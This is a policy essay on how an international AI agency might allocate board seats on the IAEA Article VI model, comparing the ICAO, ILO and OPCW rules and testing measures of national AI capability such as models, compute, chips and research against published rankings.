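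ICAO's published rules of procedure do not specify any data for deciding which states are important. Members vote by secret ballot, and a candidate needs votes from a majority of the states taking part. A state that loses in the first part of the election automatically becomes a candidate in the second unless it withdraws, and it can stand again in the third. The Assembly, where every member has a vote, also decides at each election how many seats each part will have.

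In September 2025 the Assembly elected ten states in the first part, twelve in the second and fourteen in the third. According to ICAO, the first ten were Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. India was in the second group. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were in the third, alongside Belize and Mali, although the Emirates have one of the world's largest airline industries. The "chief importance" category is evidently not a ranking by traffic. But a state in the wrong category loses little, because every Council member has the same vote and three-year term.

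Russia lost its first-category seat on the UN aviation council in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, and was left with no seat. It asked for an additional vote, which set off a procedural review, according to The Express Tribune's *Russia loses UN aviation council seat in Ukraine rebuke*, but did not get the seat back.

Russia tried again on 27 September 2025 and received 87 votes when it needed 93, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025). A threshold of 93 means that 184 or 185 states voted, so nearly half supported Russia. Russia's representative called for a repeat ballot, but the Assembly refused, according to GDN Online's *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke*. When new seats opened in November 2026, Russia did not stand, according to Ukraine's foreign ministry.

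Those seats came from an amendment that enlarged the Council from 36 members to 40. ICAO's members signed it on 6 October 2016, and it took effect on 12 June 2026, when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify it, according to CAPA's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026). ICAO then called an extraordinary Assembly to fill the seats. On 20 November, Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026).

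ICAO completed its amendment to add seats in less than ten years, while the IAEA has not completed its own in 27. This is probably because ICAO's amendment changed only the number of seats. It did not divide the new seats among regions or require a list of which state belongs to which region, so governments had much less to object to. Unlike at the IAEA, new members did not raise the number of ratifications needed, because ICAO's Assembly fixed that number when it approved the amendment. This hardly mattered, since two-thirds of today's 193 members would be 129, only one more than the number it set.

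The absence of regional quotas on the ICAO Council has not hurt Africa. *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026) lists nine African states among the new Council's 40 members, or 23%, compared with Africa's average share of 15% on the IAEA's Board. African states are numerous enough to matter in any election by the whole membership, but at the IAEA a quota fixed in 1970 limits them. Africa's share of the ICAO Council could change in 2028, when all 40 seats will be open again.

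### The four rules beside Article VI

| | Reserved seats | Who decides | Evidence | How often | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 13 of 35 (37%) | Outgoing Board | None specified except source materials | Every year | None |
| ILO | 10 of 28 government seats (36%) | Governing Body, after an impartial committee | None specified | "As occasion requires" | Appeal to the conference |
| OPCW | 16 of 41 (39%) | Regional group, then election by all members | Published data on chemical industry | Every two years | No appeal, but a state can contest the election |
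| CTBT (not in force) | At least 20 of 51 (39%) | Regional group, then election by all members | International data and three indicators | Every election | No appeal, but a state can contest the election |
| ICAO | 10 of 40 (25%) | All members, by secret ballot | None specified | Every three years | A losing candidate can stand in the next part |

Fixing the number of reserved seats is the easiest improvement to Article VI, because the size of the body would no longer depend on where the leading states are. The OPCW and the CTBT fix the number for each region. As a result, the state with the sixth-largest chemical industry in the Western group may have no reserved seat even if its industry is larger than any in Africa. The ILO avoids this problem by fixing only a worldwide total of ten, but its rule does not require those seats to be spread across regions.

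A list of regions in the founding treaty would have prevented the IAEA's longest dispute. The best time to agree on such a list is before any state has a seat to protect. But disagreement over a single entry could then delay the whole treaty, and a list that can only be changed by consensus may remain in force after the political conditions behind it have changed.

The ILO's committee and right of appeal address a different weakness, which is that the Board can choose states without giving reasons. Both are worth copying, but with a fixed date for each review. Without one, states already on the list can stay there for as long as nobody asks for a review. Giving those states a veto over amendments makes this problem worse, and the case for reserving seats does not require it.

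The precision of the criteria seems to have only a limited effect on which states get seats. Seven states (Brazil, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United States) are among the ILO's ten, were elected in ICAO's first category in 2025 and held designated seats at the IAEA in 2025–26. All seven were also on the OPCW's Council in 2024–25. The four organizations' rules use different evidence or none, but large economies tend to lead in labour, aviation, chemicals and nuclear power alike, and their governments have the diplomats and influence to turn that lead into seats.

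The method of selection mattered more in Russia's case. ICAO's members did not re-elect Russia to their council in 2022, and the OPCW's members did the same in 2023, while the IAEA's Board kept designating it. Election by the whole membership makes a council's composition more legitimate, but it cannot guarantee seats for the states with the most to inspect or regulate. Designation by a small board comes closer to guaranteeing those seats, which makes it harder to defend to the other member states.

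## What "most advanced in AI" could measure

An international AI agency that copied Article VI would have to define "most advanced in AI" or leave its board to decide without a definition, as the IAEA does. A state could qualify by developing frontier models, hosting compute, producing chips, doing research, using AI across its economy or testing models for safety. The United States and China lead on most of these measures. The order below them depends heavily on which measure the agency chooses, and under Article VI it would have to rank well more than two states.

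### Developing frontier models

On the plainest reading, the most advanced states are those whose developers build the best models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts "notable" models by country. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for reasons such as record performance or heavy citation. In 2025 the United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5. Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each.

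A notable model need not be a frontier model, and the count gives a small specialized system the same weight as the strongest general one. Comparing performance avoids this problem but puts the two leaders much closer together. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464 on Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The institute calls this a lead of 2.7%, but percentages mean little on Arena's scale, which converts a difference in points into an expected share of votes:

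Expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 56%

Users would therefore prefer the American model in about 56% of the comparisons that had a winner.

Counts of models also change after publication. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025. But Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, and in the updated data every major country released fewer models in 2025 than in 2024. So China's figure for 2024 must now be above 30, more than double the 15 first published.

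A government could raise its count cheaply by paying for many small models, or by adapting a foreign open-weight model (one that anybody may download and modify) and presenting it as a national one. The AI Index credits a model to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a model with authors at American and British institutions counts once for each country. Poleg, who publishes a dashboard using the same Epoch AI data, gives each country half the credit instead. By that method, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

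### Compute on a state's territory

Compute is AI's closest equivalent to generating capacity. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The AI Index puts the world total at about 17.1 million at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other states.

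Counting data centers gives a different and much worse ranking. The United States has 5,427, Germany 529, Britain 523 and China 449. Germany ranks second, yet *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Germany, Britain and Japan as having a marginal role in the large systems used for AI. The AI Index itself warns that the count ignores the size of the data centers and how much computing they do.

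Even an accurate figure for compute would be a rough guide to frontier capability. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other work, which can include recommending videos and running older models.

A government can raise its total by attracting foreign companies, even without a domestic AI industry. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that speed matters more to these companies than tax incentives or cheap electricity. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. Faster permits and grid connections would therefore move a state up the ranking. The added capacity would be real, but it would reflect the state's planning system more than its technology.

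Some published totals are wrong. UAE Preferred's *UAE Ranks Second Globally in AI Superpower Rankings* (2025) credits the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million H100-equivalents from just over 188,000 chips, which would make each chip as powerful as about 120 H100s. The figure comes from TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025), which gives the United States 39.7 million. Together, the two figures are almost four times the world's total. TRG drew on an Epoch AI dataset that also includes planned systems, so it probably counted unbuilt data centers.

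Other governments have reason to understate their compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Declaring these chips would help China's claim to a seat but would also reveal the scale of the smuggling.

### Chips and the machines that make them

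No country makes AI chips alone. The American company Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, including Nvidia's. The main makers of the fast memory these chips need are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China is trying to build its own supply, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

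A measure of chip production would identify the states that could stop others from building AI, which is different from being able to build it themselves. Anyone using this measure would also have to decide whether designing a chip counts for more than fabricating it.

Trade statistics are a poor measure of which states are most advanced in AI. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* reports that a standard dataset puts Taiwan's exports under "Other Asia". This group had the largest share of the trade in integrated circuits in 2024, at 23.9%, ahead of China at 17.6% and South Korea at 17.2%. The category covers all chips, not only those for AI, and the data also count goods that a state merely re-exports. A state could therefore raise its rank by becoming a transit hub or by subsidizing factories that make older chips.

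### Whether chips are the source materials of AI

An AI agency could count chip production towards being "most advanced", as Article VI counts uranium production, and for a similar political reason. The agency would need chipmakers' sales records to find out where developers could train large models, and the governments of chipmaking states could withhold those records.

Chips are technically closer to enriched uranium than to uranium ore. The counterpart of ore would be minerals such as quartz and gallium, which a state can mine without any skill in computing. Fabricating a leading chip is among the hardest things any industry does, so including chips would stretch the words "most advanced" less than including uranium did. AI developers are also more dependent on their supplier, since they rely on one foundry, while the founders of the IAEA could turn to several uranium producers.

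Naming chips in the treaty could leave it outdated, as happened with source materials in the IAEA Statute. Article VI still mentions source materials, although their producers lost their reserved seats in 1973. TSMC began operating in the United States in 2025, and new chip designs or factories could spread production further. If the treaty referred to "essential inputs" instead, the board could count chips while they are scarce and something else later.

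### Research and talent

China leads in the quantity of research. In 2024 it produced 17.8% of the world's English-language AI publications, compared with 11.1% for Europe, 7.6% for India and 7.3% for the United States, according to Stanford HAI. But 39.3% of the publications in the database have no country assigned, and the database excludes work in Chinese.

China's lead narrows or reverses when patents and papers are judged by citations. China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12.1%, but American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 46 had an author in the United States and 41 had one in China. Each paper is counted once for every place where it has an author, so the ten leading places have a combined total of 155.

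The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, although the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head. As in India's dispute with the ILO in 1919, the choice between totals and per-head figures can determine whether a small, rich state outranks a large one.

Most AI papers also come from people other than those who build the leading models. Academics wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024, while companies produced 92% of notable models in 2025 and increasingly kept their methods secret. A state could therefore score well on research without having a developer near the frontier.

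Governments can inflate these figures more easily than they can most other measures. They can subsidize patent applications or reward academics for every paper. Universities can pay well-known foreign scholars for a second affiliation, which would give the country credit for each of their papers.

### Use across the economy

A state might also count as advanced if its factories, hospitals and offices use AI widely. The best figures on this are for industrial robots, although many of them use little AI. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* (2026).

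*The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (Fierce Network, 2026) tries to rank economies by how well they use AI. China comes first with 96.0 points, followed by South Korea, Sweden, Singapore and Finland. The United States, which builds the most notable models, is tenth. The index is one trade publication's opinion, but it shows how much a state's rank can depend on what is measured.

How much a state uses AI has little to do with whether an agency needs its cooperation. A state can use AI throughout its economy while importing every model, just as it can buy all its reactors abroad. The measure is also easy to inflate, because a government can count a firm as using AI if one employee has used a chatbot once.

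Investment is easier to count, but it measures funding rather than technical capability. The Next Web reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out most Chinese state spending, so they probably exaggerate the gap.

### Capacity to test models for safety

An agency concerned with safety would need people who can find out what a model can do before it causes harm. Nobody publishes a reliable ranking of states by their ability to do this. The closest measure is the number of papers on responsible AI. China published 812 in 2025 and the United States 394, according to CIW. The United States had published more in 2024.

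Examining a model takes skilled staff, compute and the developer's permission, so a state that publishes many papers may still be unable to do it. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested some leading models before their release, but a count of papers does not capture that access, which depends on agreements with companies.

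A useful measure would include how many evaluators a state employs, how much compute they have, what access they have to unreleased models and how many evaluations they publish. Without these details, a government could qualify by opening an institute that has no models to test. This is the only one of the six measures that would reward states mainly for something the agency needs them to do.

### The measures beside the IAEA's seven headings

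The table places the AI measures beside the headings from the IAEA expert group's list of criteria. It keeps the question marks the group used for disputed items.

| IAEA heading | Closest AI measure | Current figures | Could an agency count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Frontier models; compute on a state's territory | United States 50 notable models, China 30; United States 72% of compute, China about 10% | Yes, though partly from estimates |
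| Source material and the fuel cycle | Chips, memory and chipmaking machines | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands lead at different stages | Yes, from company records |
| Radiation protection and nuclear safety | Capacity to test models | No direct figure; China 812 papers on responsible AI, United States 394 | Partly |
| Research and development | Papers, patents and researchers | China 17.8% of papers and 74.2% of patents; the United States has the most researchers | Yes |
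| Nuclear applications | Use across the economy | China 54% of new industrial robots | Partly |
| Contribution to international collaboration; payments to the agency (?) | Sharing models, compute and training with other states | No agreed figure | Partly |
| Safeguards and non-proliferation (?) | Accepting inspections; controlling exports of chips and models | None yet | Mostly yes or no |

The two leading AI powers would probably disagree about the last two headings. According to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in downloads, so China could ask for credit for sharing them. The United States could reply that releasing a powerful model to everyone is a form of proliferation. It could also claim credit for its controls on chip exports, which China regards as an attempt to hold it back.

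### Assigning companies to states

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, so an agency would have to decide which state to credit for each. Private utilities run most American reactors too, but a reactor stays where it was built, while an AI company can move its headquarters, employ researchers in several countries and train a model in a data center thousands of miles away.

Google DeepMind shows how much the rule matters. The lab, which builds Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The AI Index's table of organizations counts its work under Google, which had 12 notable models in 2025. The table of countries lists one notable model for Britain. If the agency assigned models by the developer's headquarters, Britain's total could be far higher.

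A model is best credited to the state whose law governs the company that controls the finished model. That government can order the company to admit inspectors or delay a release, so its consent is the one the agency needs most. Under this rule, DeepMind's models would count for the United States rather than Britain. The rule would also encourage governments to compete for company registrations, which the agency could limit by continuing to credit a company's former state for a few years after it moves.

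Compute raises a separate problem because its host, owner and user may come from different states. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is close to the 72% that has gone to the United States, but the two figures measure different things, since American companies own data centers abroad and other owners have chips in America. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. For example, a developer in France could rent an American company's chips in Norway.

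Territory is the most practical test for assigning compute to a state. The host government controls the building's electricity and can let inspectors in, whoever owns the chips. A company's home government may have more influence over what the chips do, but the agency could account for that when it assigned models to states. Counting a data center for both the host and the owner's state would let two states claim the same capacity.

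### Taiwan, the Netherlands and the European Union

Taiwan may matter more to the supply of AI than any state except the United States, but it is not a member of the United Nations, and China claims it as a province. If the agency admitted only generally recognized states, TSMC's output would be credited to no state or would be disputed. China might ask to count it as its own, which would make China the leading chip producer on paper. Taiwan and the United States would not accept this.

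International organizations can work with Taiwan without settling its status. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and the IAEA applies safeguards there although Taiwan is not a member. An AI agency could use similar arrangements to get information from TSMC. These arrangements would not necessarily give Taiwan a seat, and China would probably resist any that did.

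The Netherlands presents no such legal difficulty, but a broad index gives little weight to its near-monopoly in one field. The Observer's Global AI Index, which combines 108 indicators, ranks the Netherlands 13th and Taiwan 16th, according to Taiwan News. Taiwan is seventh for infrastructure but 33rd for talent, and a Taiwanese official said that it mostly uses AI tools instead of creating new technologies. These rankings are reasonable for a country's AI industry as a whole but misleading for identifying states whose cooperation the agency cannot do without.

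The European Union could count as one party or as 27. Five EU members are among the fifteen states with the most data centers. Together they have 1,461, more than three times China's total. Europe as a whole produces more AI papers than the United States, but it had only two notable models in 2025, one of them British. Combining the EU's members would therefore strengthen its claim on research and data centers much more than on models.

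There is a good argument for treating the EU as one party, because it makes common rules for general-purpose models and trade, but its larger members would be reluctant to give up their own chances of a seat. The EU and its members all belong to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, where either the EU or its members vote on each question. An AI agency would need a similar rule for statistics, so that a French data center counted for France or for the EU but not both.

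### How quickly the measures age

Test scores stop being useful too quickly for a treaty, although they seem the most direct way to measure models. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that people can solve but that were designed to be hard for AI. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the test's organizers, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

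If governments had written a pass mark of 50% on the test into a treaty in May 2025, no state would have qualified at the time. Eighteen months later, the best model scored close to the maximum, so the test could hardly distinguish it from anything better, and weaker models would eventually pass too. The IAEA's last completed amendment to Article VI took more than five years to enter into force. If replacing the test took as long, the new test would probably also be outdated by the time it took effect.

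A fixed amount of compute has the same weakness. In the AI Index's data, 100,000 H100-equivalents were about 36% of the world total at the end of 2022, 6% a year later, 1.5% at the end of 2024 and 0.6% at the end of 2025. (The early totals leave out some chipmakers, so the true fall was somewhat smaller.) A share of the world total lasts better because the threshold rises with it. If total compute keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, a state that adds none will see its share shrink accordingly:

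Share after n years = starting share ÷ 3.3ⁿ

A state with 10% would have about 3% after one year and less than 1% after two.

The order of companies changes within weeks. On 28 October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* that a Google model led its ranking. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Meta has produced more notable models since 2014 than any company except Google, but it produced only three in 2025.

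None of this changed the order of countries, because Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are all American. The index that 刘 reports, from a Chinese state institute, has ranked the United States first for seven years and China second for six. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) notes that a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, briefly matched the best American one in February 2025, so the United States' first place is not entirely secure.

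Third place is much less stable. The table shows the top five in three indexes. The Stanford ranking comes from Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*.

| Place | Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, data for 2024 | The Observer's Global AI Index, 2025 | Fierce Network's index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States | China |
| 2 | China | China | South Korea |
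| 3 | India | Singapore | Sweden |
| 4 | South Korea | United Kingdom | Singapore |
| 5 | United Kingdom | South Korea | Finland |

India is third in Stanford's ranking and 17th in The Observer's. Sweden is third in Fierce Network's and 19th in The Observer's. These positions differ mostly because the publishers chose different indicators and weights.

### Three ways to write the rule

The simplest text would repeat "most advanced" and let the board decide which states qualify. It would never go out of date, and the board could settle awkward cases such as DeepMind or the EU quietly. But, as at the IAEA, the board could keep choosing the same states without giving reasons. That would matter more in AI, where a state's position can change faster than the board changes its choices.

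A treaty could instead adopt a published index with fixed weights, so that anybody could check the result, but the publisher would then help to choose the board. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, for example, explains that its default weights reflect its team's assessment, and lets users change them. Its eight categories include diversity and public opinion as well as research and infrastructure. In 2024 the indicators included AI laws passed, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024), so a parliament could improve its country's score by legislating.

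Publishers also revise their methods. Stanford's 2024 release ranked India fourth for 2023. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) refined the indicators, and India fell to seventh for the same year. The changes may well have improved the index, but India would have had good reason to object if a seat had depended on its ranking.

Scores also vary by publisher. For 2024, Stanford put China 41.65 points behind the United States, while the Chinese institute put it 19.96 points behind. Both scales run to 100 but combine different indicators, so neither gap is definitive. Each government could still cite an index that suited it.

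Coverage is a further problem for a rule that reserves places for every region. Stanford's tool ranks 36 countries and the Chinese index 46. The Observer's index covers the 93 countries with enough data, according to African Manager's *Tunisia drops to 85th place in Global AI Index* (2025). That is fewer than half the members of the UN. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) also separates indexes of development and adoption from those of governance and ethics, so a treaty's drafters would first have to choose which kind to use.

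A rule that referred to published data in general, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would not depend on a single publisher, but governments would argue about which data count.

A third possibility is an indicative list that the board must review at set intervals. The treaty might read: "The board shall designate the members most advanced in artificial intelligence, having regard to a list of indicators that it shall review every two years." The list could start with the six measures, and the board could drop any that no longer distinguished one state from another. Changing the list would not require a treaty amendment.

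This is the best of the three options for such a fast-moving technology, but only if the list has fewer indicators than the IAEA's 71 and, unlike the IAEA's, gives them weights. Limiting it to six or eight would force governments to say what matters, and the board should publish the figures and its reasons for each choice. Members might still fail to agree on weights. If a review failed, the old list should lapse, and the board should apply the treaty's general wording until it adopted a new list. Otherwise the states that benefited from an outdated list could keep it in force by refusing to agree.

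### Who would check the figures

Governments could report their own figures, but those competing for seats would have reason to exaggerate. Companies know the most about their own models and chips, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing important details about their largest systems. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from a few private researchers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how the group uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of large sites. Thirteen American data centers in its database held about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide at the time. Epoch AI has also estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. But satellite images cannot show which model is running inside or who has rented the chips.

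Official records can contradict each other. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a difference that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat the available figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds because little information is public. Such gaps would leave China in second place, but much smaller ones could change the order among the states that share the remaining 18% of compute.

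The agency should therefore have its own statistical staff, as the IAEA does for its reactor database. States would declare their compute, models and testing capacity, and the staff would compare the declarations with customs records, company accounts and satellite images. If a state refused to provide evidence, the staff could use the lowest well-supported estimate. Withholding evidence would then weaken the state's claim to a seat, and the agency would not have to guess how much the state was hiding.

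## Applying the Article VI rule to AI

An AI company, the UN Secretary-General and several researchers have called for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Most describe what the agency would do but not how states would get onto its board. Published rankings can show what would happen if the drafters copied Article VI.

### Proposals for an AI agency's board

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman and two colleagues, says the world will likely need "something like an IAEA" for work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The authority would cover every project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. The post does not mention a board. It calls for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits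 for AI, but says OpenAI did not yet know how to arrange this.

OpenAI has since backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). A leading role for one state would go further than Article VI, which gives the United States one vote and a seat that lapses every year.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres also welcomed calls for a UN body on AI and, in a speech quoted in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, named the IAEA, ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. The IAEA's outgoing Board designates some members of the next one, whereas ICAO's members elect the whole Council and every member government can take part in the climate panel's plenary. The advisory body that Guterres appointed did not recommend an agency in its 2024 report.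 Amandeep Singh Gill, a member of the body, said that the world did not need one yet but might later, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

Chesterman (2021), a law professor in Singapore, looked more closely at the IAEA's structure when he proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. He thinks the IAEA is more effective because a small Board supervises it throughout the year. He would include ways for companies, academics and activists to take part in the new agency, but thinks its authority has to come from states. He also calls managing "the privileges of the powerful" one of the trickiest parts of building an international institution. He does not say which states would sit on the new agency's board or who would choose them.

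*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar agency that would develop in five phases, from shared testing of models to inspections of data centers. It does not discuss board seats. According to the paper, an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes China, because of general antagonism, China's objections to controls on chip exports, and Western fears of espionage. The agency would grow out of a network that the European Union agreed to form with ten states: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article VI ranks only members, so if those ten states founded the agency, all of them would be among its ten most advanced members and the rule would exclude none of them.

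The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) is much more specific. It would halt the most powerful training runs and set up an Executive Council, starting with two members, the United States and China. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. The two could invite other governments to join a debate and see sensitive information, but not to vote.

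This Council only slightly resembles the Board of Governors, although the drafters write that it "emulates" the Board. The Board has 35 members, decides by majority and gives nobody a veto. The draft leaves any further seats to negotiation. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with AI risk, describes the Council as consisting "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two countries. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Robinson (2025) also begins with these countries, proposing immediate negotiations between Washington and Beijing to establish a UN-convened agency by 2028.

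China has taken the opposite approach with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement. Every member sits on its Council, and none has a reserved seat. The Council will seek consensus and, if that fails, decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting (Magliveras 2026). Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision if all 29 signatories joined, but the quorum would then be 20, and two-thirds of 20 is 14 if nobody abstains.

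WAICO had 37 members by August, none from the G7, according to the list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). It is not yet in operation because the agreement needs three ratifications. China became the first member to approve it in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO can treat its members equally because it requires little of them. It plans to train officials, coordinate standards and match suppliers of AI with countries that want it. It has no inspectors, so it can work without American consent.

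Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have paid little attention to seats either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists four common criticisms, none of them about who would sit on the board. They are the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the role of private companies, and the lack of agreement about the risks.

### Three rankings and three boards

The following example puts three published rankings through Article VI. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and it rests on these assumptions:

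- The AI agency has the same members and areas as the IAEA, and its board follows the ranking strictly.
- Members of the European Union count separately. Hong Kong counts with China, and Taiwan is not a candidate.
- A state that belongs to no area can be one of the ten leading states but cannot hold a seat added for an area. Israel is the only state this affects.
- If a ranking does not identify the leading state in an area, the seat goes to the state there with the most data centers.

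The ranking for frontier models is based on the total number of notable models that Stanford's AI Index credited to each country from 2023 through 2025. It covers three years because the index lists only six states with a notable model in 2025. The totals are probably too low, since Epoch AI has since added older models to its data, but they give a clear top ten.

The number of data centers is a crude substitute for compute, used here because published estimates of AI compute often give separate figures only for the United States and China. The composite ranking comes from Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, with data for 2024. It covers only 36 countries, too few to identify the leading state in every area.

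| Area | Notable models, 2023–25 | Data centers, 2025 | Composite index, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | Canada, United States | Canada, United States |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, United Kingdom | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | Spain, United Kingdom |
| Far East | China, South Korea | China, Japan | China, Japan, South Korea |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Singapore | Australia | Singapore |
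| Middle East and South Asia | United Arab Emirates | India (added) | India, United Arab Emirates |
| Eastern Europe | Russia (added) | Russia | Russia (added) |
| Latin America | Brazil (added) | Brazil (added) | Brazil (added) |
| Africa | Egypt (added) | South Africa (added) | South Africa (added) |
| No area | Israel | | |
| Designated seats | 13 | 13 | 13 |

In each ranking the top ten lie in five areas, so the board has to add three states and reaches the IAEA's present total of thirteen. The number of seats is the same each time, but the states holding them are not:

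- Six states are on all three boards: Brazil, Canada, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- Eight are on two: France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.
- Five are on one: Australia, Egypt, Israel, the Netherlands and Spain.

Nineteen states therefore get a seat under at least one measure, and for thirteen of them the seat depends on which measure is used. Only Britain, Canada, China and the United States are in the top ten of every ranking. Russia and Brazil also appear on every board, although neither is on any of the AI Index's three yearly lists of notable models. They qualify for seats added by area because Russia has the most data centers in Eastern Europe and Brazil has the most in Latin America.

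Applying the Article VI rule to data center counts gives exactly the thirteen states that the IAEA designated for 2025–26. The exact match is partly luck. Japan is tenth with 222 data centers, and Brazil is next with 197. If Brazil overtook Japan, the top ten would cover six areas, Japan would lose its seat and the total would fall to twelve. A close match is still unsurprising, because large, rich countries tend to have many data centers as well as long-established nuclear industries.

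Very little evidence could decide who gets Africa's seat. Egypt wins if states are ranked by notable models, with two from 2023, while South Africa wins if they are ranked by data centers. A ranking by supercomputers might produce a third winner. The 2024 report of the United Nations advisory body found only one African country, probably Morocco, among the hosts of the world's 300 most powerful computing clusters. Any of these states that lost the seat could cite a measure on which it led.

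Israel's place depends on how the agency treats states outside every area. If they could not serve on the Board, as its chairman argued in 1997, Israel would drop out of the models ranking and Egypt would become tenth. The ten would then include an African state, so the number of designated seats would fall to twelve. Assigning Israel to the Middle East and South Asia or to Western Europe would change nothing, because other states in the top ten already represent both areas.

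### Testing the case for designated AI seats

Supporters of designated AI seats could argue as follows:

1. An AI agency cannot work without the consent, information and expertise of the leading states.
2. Those states can withhold all three.
3. They will do so unless the agency guarantees them a seat.
4. About ten states are in this position.
5. The agency should therefore designate about ten leading states.

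The United States and China would both need to consent, because if either stayed out, the other would be reluctant to accept limits that its main rival could ignore. The two have not yet agreed on a common forum. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in which the G7 leaders met AI executives in France, the UN brought all 193 members together in Geneva, and China prepared its own conference in Shanghai.

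An agency could start without one of the two, but this would have drawbacks. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a smaller international project to build human-level AI more feasible than one led by the UN, but less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict.

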